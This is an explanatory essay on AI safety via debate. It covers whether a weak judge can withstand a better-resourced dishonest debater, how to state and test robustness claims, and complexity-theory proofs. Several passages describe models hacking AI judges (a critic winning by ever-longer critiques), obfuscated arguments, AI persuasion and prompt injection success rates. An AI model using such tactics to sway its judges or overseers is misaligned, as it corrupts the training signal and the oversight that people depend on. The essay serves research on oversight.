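# Can debate before a judge withstand well-resourced manipulators?

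## How debate before a judge works, and what a well-resourced attacker brings

In AI safety, debate is a procedure for getting a reliable answer from parties whom nobody can simply trust. Two debaters, who may be AI systems or people, argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge picks one. The judge is usually the weakest participant, either a person without the relevant expertise or a smaller AI model than the ones debating. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), three researchers at OpenAI, proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check themselves. Courts work in a similar way and have the same obvious weakness, which is that one side may have far more resources than the other.

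### One debate, turn by turn

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) turns a short detective story into a debate between two language models. In the story, Eleanor Williams leaves her diamond necklace on her bed during a cocktail party, and by the end of the evening it is gone. The experimenters tell one debater to accuse Fiona Duncan, a quiet guest who did steal it, and the other to accuse Colonel Barrow, a noisy guest who didn't. Both debaters have the whole story, but the judge hasn't read any of it and learns only what they choose to tell.

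The two sides alternate, speaking three times each. In the opening turns, they present true facts that favour their side but don't yet accuse anyone. The colonel's accuser might mention his baggy suit with its oversized pockets and his trip to the restroom, a few steps from the bedroom. Duncan's accuser might mention that she left the room shortly after him, and that the hostess had hung up the colonel's coat when he arrived. Each side then makes its accusation, and the colonel's accuser argues that his pockets would easily hide a necklace. Neither side may introduce new evidence in the rebuttals, but Duncan's accuser can return to the coat, which was in the closet, so the colonel didn't have those pockets with him when he went down the hall. The judge then names a culprit.

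A judge who heard only the colonel's accuser would know about the pockets but not the closet. The correction has to come from an opponent with a motive to look for it, so debate depends on that opponent's ability.

The details vary between experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier work found that judges favoured whoever spoke second. Each turn is limited to 100 words. One question is whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for exploratory research into them.

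### The alternatives: consultancy and direct judging

To test whether adding a second debater helps, experimenters compare debate with simpler arrangements. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran consultancy twice on each question, with the adviser defending the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The study also included an "open" version in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In direct judging, the judge answers without an adviser.

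Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half the time the adviser is arguing for a falsehood and nobody is there to object. Direct judging is a harder baseline, since a judge who hears no arguments cannot be talked out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues build something close to it into the debate by asking every judge for an answer before and after. This lets them count both the judges whom the debate corrected and those it misled. The second count matters at least as much as the first for assessing manipulation.

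### Why the 2018 proposal took this form

AI developers train their systems partly on human judgments of what the systems produce. This works as long as people can recognise good work. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public account of the proposal, gives the example of a system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots, whose behaviour may be too complex for a person to follow. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a simpler example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The usual name for this difficulty is scalable oversight.

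Irving and colleagues proposed giving the search for flaws to a second AI as capable as the first. In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of argument and never covers everything relevant to the choice. A debater who drops that line and starts another (Hawaii, say) loses. If both debaters are good, each has already steered towards its strongest line, so the one the judge sees is evidence about the lines they did not pursue.

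All this rests on the three authors' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth. They supported the claim with a parallel from complexity theory, where a limited but error-free judge can settle far harder questions by watching a debate than by checking answers directly, but they said that whether it holds for real judges had to be tested by experiment. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were blunter about the risk that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. They argued that a judge who can follow an argument and change course does better with debate than unaided, while a judge with a strong enough bias rewards the debater who plays to it. They guessed that debate succeeds above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but called this an intuition.

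In the original 2018 design, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so no one has to lie. Most later experiments instead assign one side the wrong answer, which guarantees that the test includes a liar.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. They had trained it on random selections of non-black pixels, and it named the digit correctly from six such pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the full image, and each declared a digit at the start, one true and one false. They took turns uncovering pixels, three each, and the debater whose digit the classifier then rated as more likely won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels instead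 of six, the classifier was correct 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images.

OpenAI explains the gain by saying that a picture of a 5 probably has more pixels that point convincingly to a 5 than to any other digit. If the dishonest debater claims the 5 is a 6 and reveals the curve at the bottom, the honest debater responds by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

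The experimenters favored the liar by playing out all nine possible lies for every image and giving it the win if any of them succeeded. But they also required the liar to stick to the digit it had declared. When they dropped that rule and let the liar win if the classifier chose any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%, which was still above the starting point but much less impressive. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because the debaters could show only non-black pixels and so could never point to a gap.

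So even here the judge had weaknesses, and the liar found them. But the two debaters were evenly matched. Both searched for good moves by the same method, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge, and neither could fake a pixel. The result favours the premise when evenly matched debaters argue over genuine evidence, but the experiment didn't test debates in which one side had an advantage.

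### What a verdict is for

Irving and colleagues wanted verdicts mainly as a training signal. Over many debates, training reinforces whatever won, and the trained system can then answer without a debate or a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this method on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One player writes a solution, a second attacks it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes favour the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

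The other use is to make a particular decision, such as whether to act on a research finding or hold a defendant liable. Debate can serve both uses at once. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe an AI research assistant that works inside an AI company while its training by debate continues. Their argument for its safety can hold despite some wrong verdicts, provided a small number of bad answers cannot do great harm.

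When debate is used for training, a trick that wins slightly too often is rewarded each time it works, until the system has learned the trick instead of the task. When the verdict settles a single decision, an attacker needs only one win at the right moment. Many experiments measure single verdicts without any training and treat them as a proxy for the training signal. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2024 study this way.

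### What an attacker may have more of

The 2018 design assumes debaters of roughly equal strength, which is easy to arrange in training because one model can play both sides. Irving and colleagues warned that a debater who far outmatches the other might get away with lies that the weaker one cannot expose. A well-resourced attacker is in that position, defending a wrong answer with much more of some useful resource than its opponent or the judge has. Manipulation here means moving the verdict by methods that would work just as well for a right answer as for a wrong one. The resource can be any of several things, which cause harm in different ways.

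An attacker with computing power during the debate can draft thousands of replies in private and send the one most likely to sway the judge. The computing power may also help the attacker construct an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. The honest debater may be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to show where. Buhl and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw in older debate protocols.

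Persuasive skill changes how the same facts strike the judge, and it need not mean eloquence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. They attribute the advantage largely to how much information the AI could put in each reply. Each persuader spoke to the listener without an opponent, so the setting was closer to consultancy than to debate. The researchers still warn that campaigns with the best AI could beat rivals who have the stronger case.

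An attacker with private information can quote the parts of a document that help its case and leave out those that hurt it. In many experiments, both debaters can read an article that the judge cannot, so each can supply what the other omits. An honest debater who can't read the article can't correct the attacker's omissions. Irving and colleagues give the extreme example of a coin toss, where no amount of debate can establish how the coin landed if nobody ever shows it.

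An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. A lie that fools a judge one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The attacker can also test and revise the lie before the judge sees it. Liu and colleagues rewrote each of their manipulated debates until at least one of six test models moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and only then showed it to people.

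An attacker who practices against the same judge learns the mistakes that judge makes whatever the question. Winning by exploiting these mistakes is called judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a fixed AI judge with no opponent, its rewards rose while its answers became less accurate. Adding a critic kept this in check, but in early runs the critic hacked the judge too. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem until the team imposed a word limit.

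Money buys most of the above. It also pays for expert witnesses and for evidence that the other side cannot afford to commission or answer, which can make a weak case look as well supported as a strong one. In American trials, it pays for consultants who advise on which jurors to accept. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, a 2026 study of jury selection, notes that cost sharply limits who can use these consultants and that the profession has not yet shown that its advice works.

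An honest debater could also use every resource on this list. More computing power would help them find more flaws in a lie, and a skilled advocate could make a true point easier to grasp. Debate becomes vulnerable when the attacker's extra resources help the falsehood more than the opponent's smaller resources can help the truth.

### Resisting manipulation and detecting it

A judge resists manipulation if the verdict is right despite it, and detects manipulation if the judge can say that it happened and, preferably, which side did it. A judge can resist a trick without noticing it if the opponent rebuts it well, or can notice a trick and still be persuaded by the argument. Declining to decide also counts as a kind of resistance, since Irving and colleagues considered an honest admission of ignorance harmless and a successful lie potentially disastrous.

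Liu and colleagues measured how much manipulation sways judges and how often the same judges notice it. Each of their 369 participants judged one detective debate. In most of the debates, only one side used a manipulative style of argument, and that side was sometimes accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. When asked afterwards, only 30% correctly named that side. Of those who did, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the other participants.

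Noticing the trick may have protected them, but they were asked only after giving their verdicts, and people who had already rejected a side could have been readier to call it biased. The 48% is also not a failure rate, because the manipulated side was often right, and a judge who always voted against whoever used a trick would have convicted some innocent suspects.

Detecting manipulation makes it possible to discard the verdict, withhold the training reward or call in another judge. A judge who reaches the right verdict without noticing the manipulation leaves no warning for the next case. The 2018 design leaves much of the detection to the opponent, who can win by exposing the manipulation. This is reasonable when the debaters are equally capable, but when the attacker is much stronger, the opponent is the party least able to see what is going on.

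## Comparative and absolute claims of resistance to manipulation

How often a stronger attacker wins before a judge depends on the resources available to it and to the honest side. E(P, a, h) denotes the probability that the wrong side wins under protocol P when the attacker uses resources a and the honest side uses resources h. Both a and h can be in any stated unit, such as money, computing time, hours of preparation or number of attempts. E stands for error, but unlike a judge's ordinary error rate, it assumes that someone is defending the wrong answer.

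An absolute claim sets an upper limit on E. It must specify the judge, the class of questions and h, and cover every attack that uses resources of at most a, since two attackers can use the same resources very differently. A made-up example is that no attacker with up to 100 hours of computing time wins more than 5% of debates when a particular AI model judges school physics questions and the honest debater has one hour. If any of those details is missing, nobody can test the claim. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition so vague that nobody could ever show an attacker had met it.

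The proofs about debate are absolute claims that hold only under certain conditions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) bounds the dishonest side's chance of winning even when that side has unlimited computing time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that all earlier theory of this kind treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers.

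A comparative claim puts one value of E below another and may leave both unknown.

### A case where the error can be calculated

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) defines almost the same quantity as E, the probability that the side that should lose wins. In its running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have gone with higher or lower productivity, and asks two partisan economists for four historical examples each. The politician will check all eight, and an economist who submits a false one loses immediately. One economist has 32 genuine examples and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from this request alone.

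One of their solutions is to rank the possible submissions at random, announce the ranking, and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, and the one with 8 can form only 70, so the top-ranked set belongs to the weaker case about 0.2% of the time. Although the ranking has nothing to do with wages, it favours the side with more evidence because that side has more sets to choose from.

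This is an upper limit on E, but it depends on two generous assumptions: that every fabricated example is caught, and that the side that deserves to win has more to say. If a well-funded manipulator could put the 32 usable examples on the wrong side, the same rule would favour that side 99.8% of the time.

### What people compare

Most experiments compare protocols by testing whether E is lower under debate than under consultancy when the budgets are equal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison, testing whether a weaker judge identifies correct answers more accurately with debate than with consultancy or with the answer alone. It does not test the wider safety argument for debate.

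Equal budgets are hard to arrange. A consultant has no opponent, so there is nothing to spend h on, and a judge who hears two speakers may receive more information than a judge who hears one. Comparing the judge's accuracy can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let one AI model choose sides on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right equally often, but would be wrong every time against an attacker.

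A different comparison keeps the protocol fixed and gives both sides the same resources, b. Honesty has the advantage if E(P, b, b) is below one half. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure something close to this, the agent score difference. It is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when an AI argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that instead. In their example, the judge believes the AI with probability 0.8 when it is honest and 0.6 when it lies. The difference is positive, about 0.29, so the AI does better by telling the truth, although the judge is still inclined to believe the lie.

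One can also compare costs by fixing a tolerable error, say 5%, and working out how much the honest side must spend to keep E below it as the attacker's budget grows. If a tenfold increase in a only forces the honest side to double its spending, defence is cheap and a rich attacker may run out of money first. If it forces a twentyfold increase, the attacker can make the debate unaffordable for the honest side. This comparison is most directly relevant to well-funded attackers, but it assumes that the honest side can reduce the error by spending more. Some weaknesses in a judge may be impossible to correct through argument, and then no h is large enough.

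"Comparative" has another meaning in research on AI judges. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) uses it for a judge that picks the better of two texts instead of scoring each one, and reports that attacks changed the choices less often than the scores. Claims about how easily either kind of judge is manipulated can be comparative or absolute in the sense used here.

### Half the risk per attempt

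Suppose an attacker succeeds in 40% of attempts under an old protocol and 20% under a new one. These numbers are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source. The new protocol halves the attacker's success rate, which would be an impressive experimental result. But if the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail under the new protocol is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 89% of the time, compared with 99% under the old protocol.

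The improvement is still real. The attacker now needs five attempts on average instead of two and a half, which matters if each attempt is expensive or risks exposure. But keeping the risk over ten attempts below 5% would require a protocol that fails in only about 0.5% of single attempts. Halving a 40% failure rate only brings it down to 20%, and someone who knew only that the rate had halved couldn't tell how far it was from 0.5%.

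Comparisons of success rates mislead when they don't count attempts in the same way for each method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine how researchers report success rates for attacks that try to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, while an older one succeeded on 31% with a single try at each. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

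The calculation with independent attempts also has a weakness, which is that it gives every question the same chance of going wrong. Suppose instead that the protocol always fails on one question in five and never fails on the others. The average failure rate is still 20%, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen question now succeed 20% of the time instead of 89%, because repeating an attempt on the same question never changes the result. For a fixed average, uneven risk across questions can only lower the success rate of repeated independent attempts on a random question. However, an attacker who can choose which question to dispute will choose from the bad fifth and win every time. An attacker who learns from each failure violates the independence assumption in a more worrying way, because its later attempts are better than its earlier ones.

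Published measurements of a related problem, prompt injection, show the effect of uneven risk. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI model will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks got through that model's defences 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The measured figure for 100 attempts is much lower, probably because the targets that remain by then are harder to breach.

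Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, correct for this by giving each question its own chance of failure, drawn from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes. The share of questions that survive N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N raised to the power −α, where a small α means that many questions are very resistant. If α is 0.4, about 40% of the questions that survive a given number of attempts also survive ten times as many. From 100 attempts at each question, they could predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A moderate test can therefore support a fairly precise statement about a much larger number of attempts, provided that the attacker keeps using the same kind of attack.

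### Rankings that change with the budget

Uneven risk can also mean that a protocol looks better on one attempt but worse on several. Suppose protocol A fails 10% of the time on every question, while protocol B always fails on one question in five and never on the rest.

| Independent attempts at a random question | Attacker beats A | Attacker beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
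| 3 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

An experimenter who gives the attacker one attempt will recommend A, and one who allows three will recommend B. Both have measured correctly.

Reversals like this happen in practice. Feng and colleagues compared two methods of attacking the same model and found that the one that succeeded less often on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, studied defences for image classifiers, where the attacker's budget is how much it may alter a picture. Researchers usually rank such defences at one agreed budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 defences on a standard set of small images moved at least five places in the ranking. They argue that robustness is a curve and a result at a single budget is one point on it. Kenton and colleagues suspect something similar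 in debate training, where how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how accurate the judge was at the start.

Some differences between models are large enough to hold when attackers get more attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results for several models in July 2026. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% of the time with just one. More attempts can't lower an attacker's chance of success, so on this test Opus 5 was harder to attack at every limit from one attempt to fifteen. This is about as firm as a comparative result gets, but it doesn't show how often attackers would succeed with 1,000 attempts.

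### No failures in 300 trials

When testers find no successful attack, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but they haven't shown that resistance is absolute. Suppose they run 300 debates, using dishonest arguments drawn at random from a large collection, and the honest side wins every one. If the true failure rate were 1%, the honest side would win all 300 only about 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for arguments from that collection is no higher than about 1%.

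Medical statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may be inclined to call a new operation safe because none of their first patients was harmed, and traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such a limit can backfire when people use it in later calculations to be cautious. It is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and may be far from the most likely rate.

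For debate, the bigger difficulty is that the 1% applies only to that collection of arguments, drawn in those proportions. If the collection holds 1,000 kinds of argument in equal numbers, and one kind beats the judge every time, 300 random draws have a 74% chance of missing it. The testers would then correctly report an average failure rate below 1%. But an attacker who found the winning kind of argument would use nothing else, and E for that attacker would be 100%.

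Changing the setting can affect a model's resistance to manipulation as much as changing the argument. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The coding result was accurate for that environment but did not show how vulnerable the model was in the graphical one.

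Average-case figures describe results on a typical mix of arguments and questions, while worst-case figures describe the best attack available within the budget. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks that fall between the two. They estimate how likely each of a few hundred test questions is to produce a harmful answer, measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with sample size, and extend the trend to larger, untested samples. They can then forecast how dangerous the single worst question among, say, 90,000 would be. They can also forecast the chance that at least one of the 90,000 produces a harmful answer, which can be high even when no single question is very dangerous. With 900 test questions, 86% of their misuse forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

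*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using 309 questions, each worded in 25 ways. Estimates from 30% of this material reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%.

Both studies assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. That is reasonable for a large crowd of users, one of whom may stumble on a bad question by accident, but it poorly describes someone who is looking for one. A forecast of the worst of 90,000 random arguments can be quite accurate and still far underestimate what a debater achieves after months of practice against the same judge.

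### Failed searches and successful attacks

Having skilled people or AI systems search for the worst argument is a much better test than drawing arguments at random. A competent attacker with the same budget could match whatever success rate the searchers reach, so their result is a lower bound on E. An absolute claim of resistance needs an upper bound, which the search can't provide. If the searchers find nothing, the lower bound stays at zero.

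Scionis and colleagues describe the resulting confusion in tests of image classifiers, where a high robustness score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the standard test doesn't distinguish the two. They collect many attacks and keep whichever works best on each image, so adding attacks or computing time can lower the estimate of robustness but never raise it. The true value may be lower still, because the collection contains only existing attacks.

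Herley points out that in computer security, people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. He mentions using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but perhaps nobody ever tried to guess it. We can learn little from a long record without trouble unless we know who was attacking and how hard they tried.

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, because anyone can check it. If the claim is that an attacker within the budget never wins, one win by such an attacker refutes it. If the claim allows attackers to win some debates, say 5%, a single win could be luck, so critics need an attack within the budget that wins clearly more than 5% of the time. One such attack refutes the claim, however many earlier attacks failed. Critics don't have to show that it is common or that a typical attacker would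 think of it.

A failed search for attacks deserves some weight if the people conducting it had at least the budget named in the claim, knew the judge well and stood to gain from success. If several such teams using different methods all find nothing, easy attacks are probably scarce. But how scarce depends on what the teams failed to think of, and the rule of three can't put a bound on that. Willison (2026), discussing a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, accepted that such attacks had become much harder but still advised against using these systems where a successful one could do irreversible damage. If the 6,000 failures were random trials, they would put the success rate below 0.05%, but Willison was worried about someone with a more sophisticated approach, which those trials did not sample.

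### When a comparison is enough

Someone could reasonably object that this standard is impossible to meet. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* criticizes the saying that an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to be perfect. The saying divides systems into secure and insecure, and by that test every large system is insecure, which doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. The same applies to debate. A company deciding whether to accept AI-written code will use some procedure, even if it is only a quick look by a tired engineer. If the company rejects debate because nobody has proved a ceiling on E, it will have to use another procedure, which usually has no proven ceiling either. If the choice is only between procedures, the company needs to know which has the lower E at the budgets it expects to face, and a comparative claim provides that.

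A comparison of how well two protocols resist manipulation has to include attackers. Herley points out that people on a ship with lifeboats have the same voyage as people on a ship without them, unless the ship sinks. Likewise, two protocols that give equally accurate verdicts when nobody is trying to manipulate the judge may not resist manipulation equally well. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference under those conditions counts against the safeguard.

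Comparing protocols is not enough when doing nothing is also an option. Suppose a company gains 1 unit by acting on a correct verdict and loses 100 by acting on a wrong one. If an attacker contests every case, the company gains on average from relying on the verdict only if E is below about 1%. A protocol with an E of 20% is better than one with an E of 40%, but the company should use neither. It should leave the matter undecided or find some other safeguard.

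Training requires less of the judge, because a training signal works by comparison. A model that gets more reward for telling the truth than for lying will move towards telling the truth, even if some of its lies would still have fooled the judge. In the example from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 would push the model towards honesty. But the honest answer has to get more reward than the best lie that training can discover, and an experiment that compares it with an average lie doesn't test this.

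### Questions for any claim of robustness

- Which attacker? An ordinary user, a debater told to lie and a model trained for months to win are very different threats.
- Which budget, and in what unit? A success rate without a number of attempts is incomplete, and so is a number of attempts if the attacker could practise in private.
- Which judge, and on which questions? A result for one AI model may not carry over to another model or to a person, or from arithmetic to law.
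- Which opponent? Check what the honest side could spend, and whether it had access to the same documents as the attacker.
- Is the figure an average or a worst case? If testers drew the attacks at random, it is an average. If they searched for the best attack they could find, it is a lower limit on the worst case.
- Compared with what? Look for a baseline that faced the same attacker with the same number of attempts. If the claim has no baseline, look for the ceiling on E and the assumptions behind it.

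## Proofs that hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power

A proof can set an upper limit on E because it covers attacks nobody has thought of, which a failed search for attacks can't do. The proofs about debate come from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Theorists model the debaters and the judge as idealised computer programs, then show that an honest program can win against every possible opponent.

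### From checking answers to judging debates

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A program that takes n² steps on a question of n symbols does four times the work when the question doubles in length, whereas one that takes 2^n steps does twice the work for every extra symbol and soon can't finish in a practical amount of time.

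A polynomial-time judge can check answers that it could never have found. A wedding planner may spend weeks trying to seat 200 guests at ten tables without putting enemies together, but anyone can check a finished plan by walking round the room. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check. With direct judging, the judge can settle only questions in NP, because the AI can supply the proof but the judge has to check all of it alone.

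PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can reuse its memory, so a small amount can support a very long computation. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits can run through 2^100 values. Finding perfect play in a board game with a limit on the number of moves is a PSPACE problem. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE contains much harder questions than NP.

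Adding turns to a debate extends the problems a judge can decide from NP to PSPACE. When Alice alone presents a proof x, the judge learns whether there is an x that passes the check. When Bob may reply with y, the judge learns whether there is an x that passes for every y Bob could choose. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge decide harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right verdict when both debaters play optimally over polynomially many turns.

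One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is false. She divides that count in the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number.

- 0 to 15: Alice claims 7 primes (false, there are 6)
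  - 0 to 7: 4 (true)
  - 8 to 15: 3 (false, there are 2)
    - 8 to 11: 1 (true)
    - 12 to 15: 2 (false, there is 1)
      - 12 and 13: 1 (true)
      - 14 and 15: 1 (false, there are none)
        - 14: not prime (true)
        - 15: prime (false)

At each level, the judge checks that Alice's two figures add up to the one above, so her error must carry into at least one half. Bob follows the error down to 15, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. If Alice had started with the true total, she could have given true figures at every level, and Bob would have had no error to find. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers below 10^100 would take about 330 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

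### The honest side needs unlimited power too

Bob can find the false half only if he knows the true counts. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below N takes roughly √N steps, which for 10^100 is about 10^50, far more than any computer could carry out. An honest Alice would have the same problem defending the correct total.

Now suppose Alice has unlimited computing power and Bob has an ordinary computer. She overstates the total by one, and in every round she puts the error in only one of the two halves. Bob can't tell which, so he has to guess for at least the first 200 rounds. His chance of guessing right in all 200 is 1 in 2^200.

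Under the 2018 theorem, E(P, a, h) is zero for any a, but only if h is unlimited, so the theorem doesn't cover a well-resourced attacker. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a debate protocol to be doubly efficient, which means that the judge does very little work and the honest debater does not much more than it would take to solve the problem without a debate. The dishonest debater can still have unlimited computing power.

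The proofs also allow for human judgment. Some steps in an argument can be calculated, but others depend on what a person would say, such as whether a sentence is clear. The model handles steps of the second kind by querying a judgment oracle, a black box whose answers count as the truth.

Debater A argues that the answer to a question is yes, and debater B argues that it is no. A protocol consists of an honest strategy for each debater, rules for the verdict, and two thresholds, c (above one half) and s (below one half).

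- **Completeness:** for every question whose correct answer is yes, and for every opponent B′ with unlimited computing time, the verdict is yes with probability at least c when A follows the honest strategy.
- **Soundness:** for every question whose correct answer is no, and for every opponent A′ with unlimited computing time, the verdict is yes with probability at most s when B follows the honest strategy.

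The order of the conditions matters. The honest strategies come before "for every opponent", so one strategy has to work against all attacks. If the order were reversed, each attack would only need to have some good reply, and an honest debater might need to know the attack in advance to choose it. "For every question" is just as important, because a guarantee that covered only four fifths of the questions would let an attacker pick from the rest.

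The simplest protocol that meets this definition has three stages:

1. A writes out every step of the computation or argument that leads to the answer.
2. B names one step as faulty, along with the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those steps. If the disputed step follows from the others, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

If A's answer is correct and A has written out the true computation, every step follows from earlier ones and B′ has no error to point to. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be faulty, since correct steps can't lead to a wrong conclusion. B finds one by running the same computation and comparing the two versions line by line. The first line that differs is an error, because everything before it matches. A′ can use unlimited computing power to choose among all possible false versions, but each contains a faulty step that B can find the same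 way.

The outcome doesn't depend on chance, so c is 1 and s is 0. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The number of questions to the judgment oracle stays the same however large T is. The judge doesn't read the whole debate, an allowance Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination.

### A contract with one bad comma

The paper's main example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the contract has 5,000 passages and a lawyer needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 250 hours, far too long for one piece of training feedback.

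In the debate, A supplies the contract and a note on each passage explaining why it does what the client wanted. One passage reads "The seller pays for storage, and insurance during transport." According to A's note, the seller's duty to pay for storage ends on delivery. B objects to this note because the comma means "during transport" may limit only the insurance, leaving the seller to pay for storage indefinitely. The lawyer reads the sentence, the note and the objection and agrees with B, so A loses. This takes the lawyer a few minutes, and would take no longer if the contract had 50,000 passages.

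A lawyer who instead read 100 passages at random would spend five hours and have a 2% chance of finding the comma. Random checks work better when an error has to be widespread to do harm. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses them to check a single AI without an opponent. The method requires the computation to be robust, so that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If changing the result takes errors in more than 1% of the answers, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The full method is more complicated, because the AI could also lie about which questions the computation sent to the oracle.

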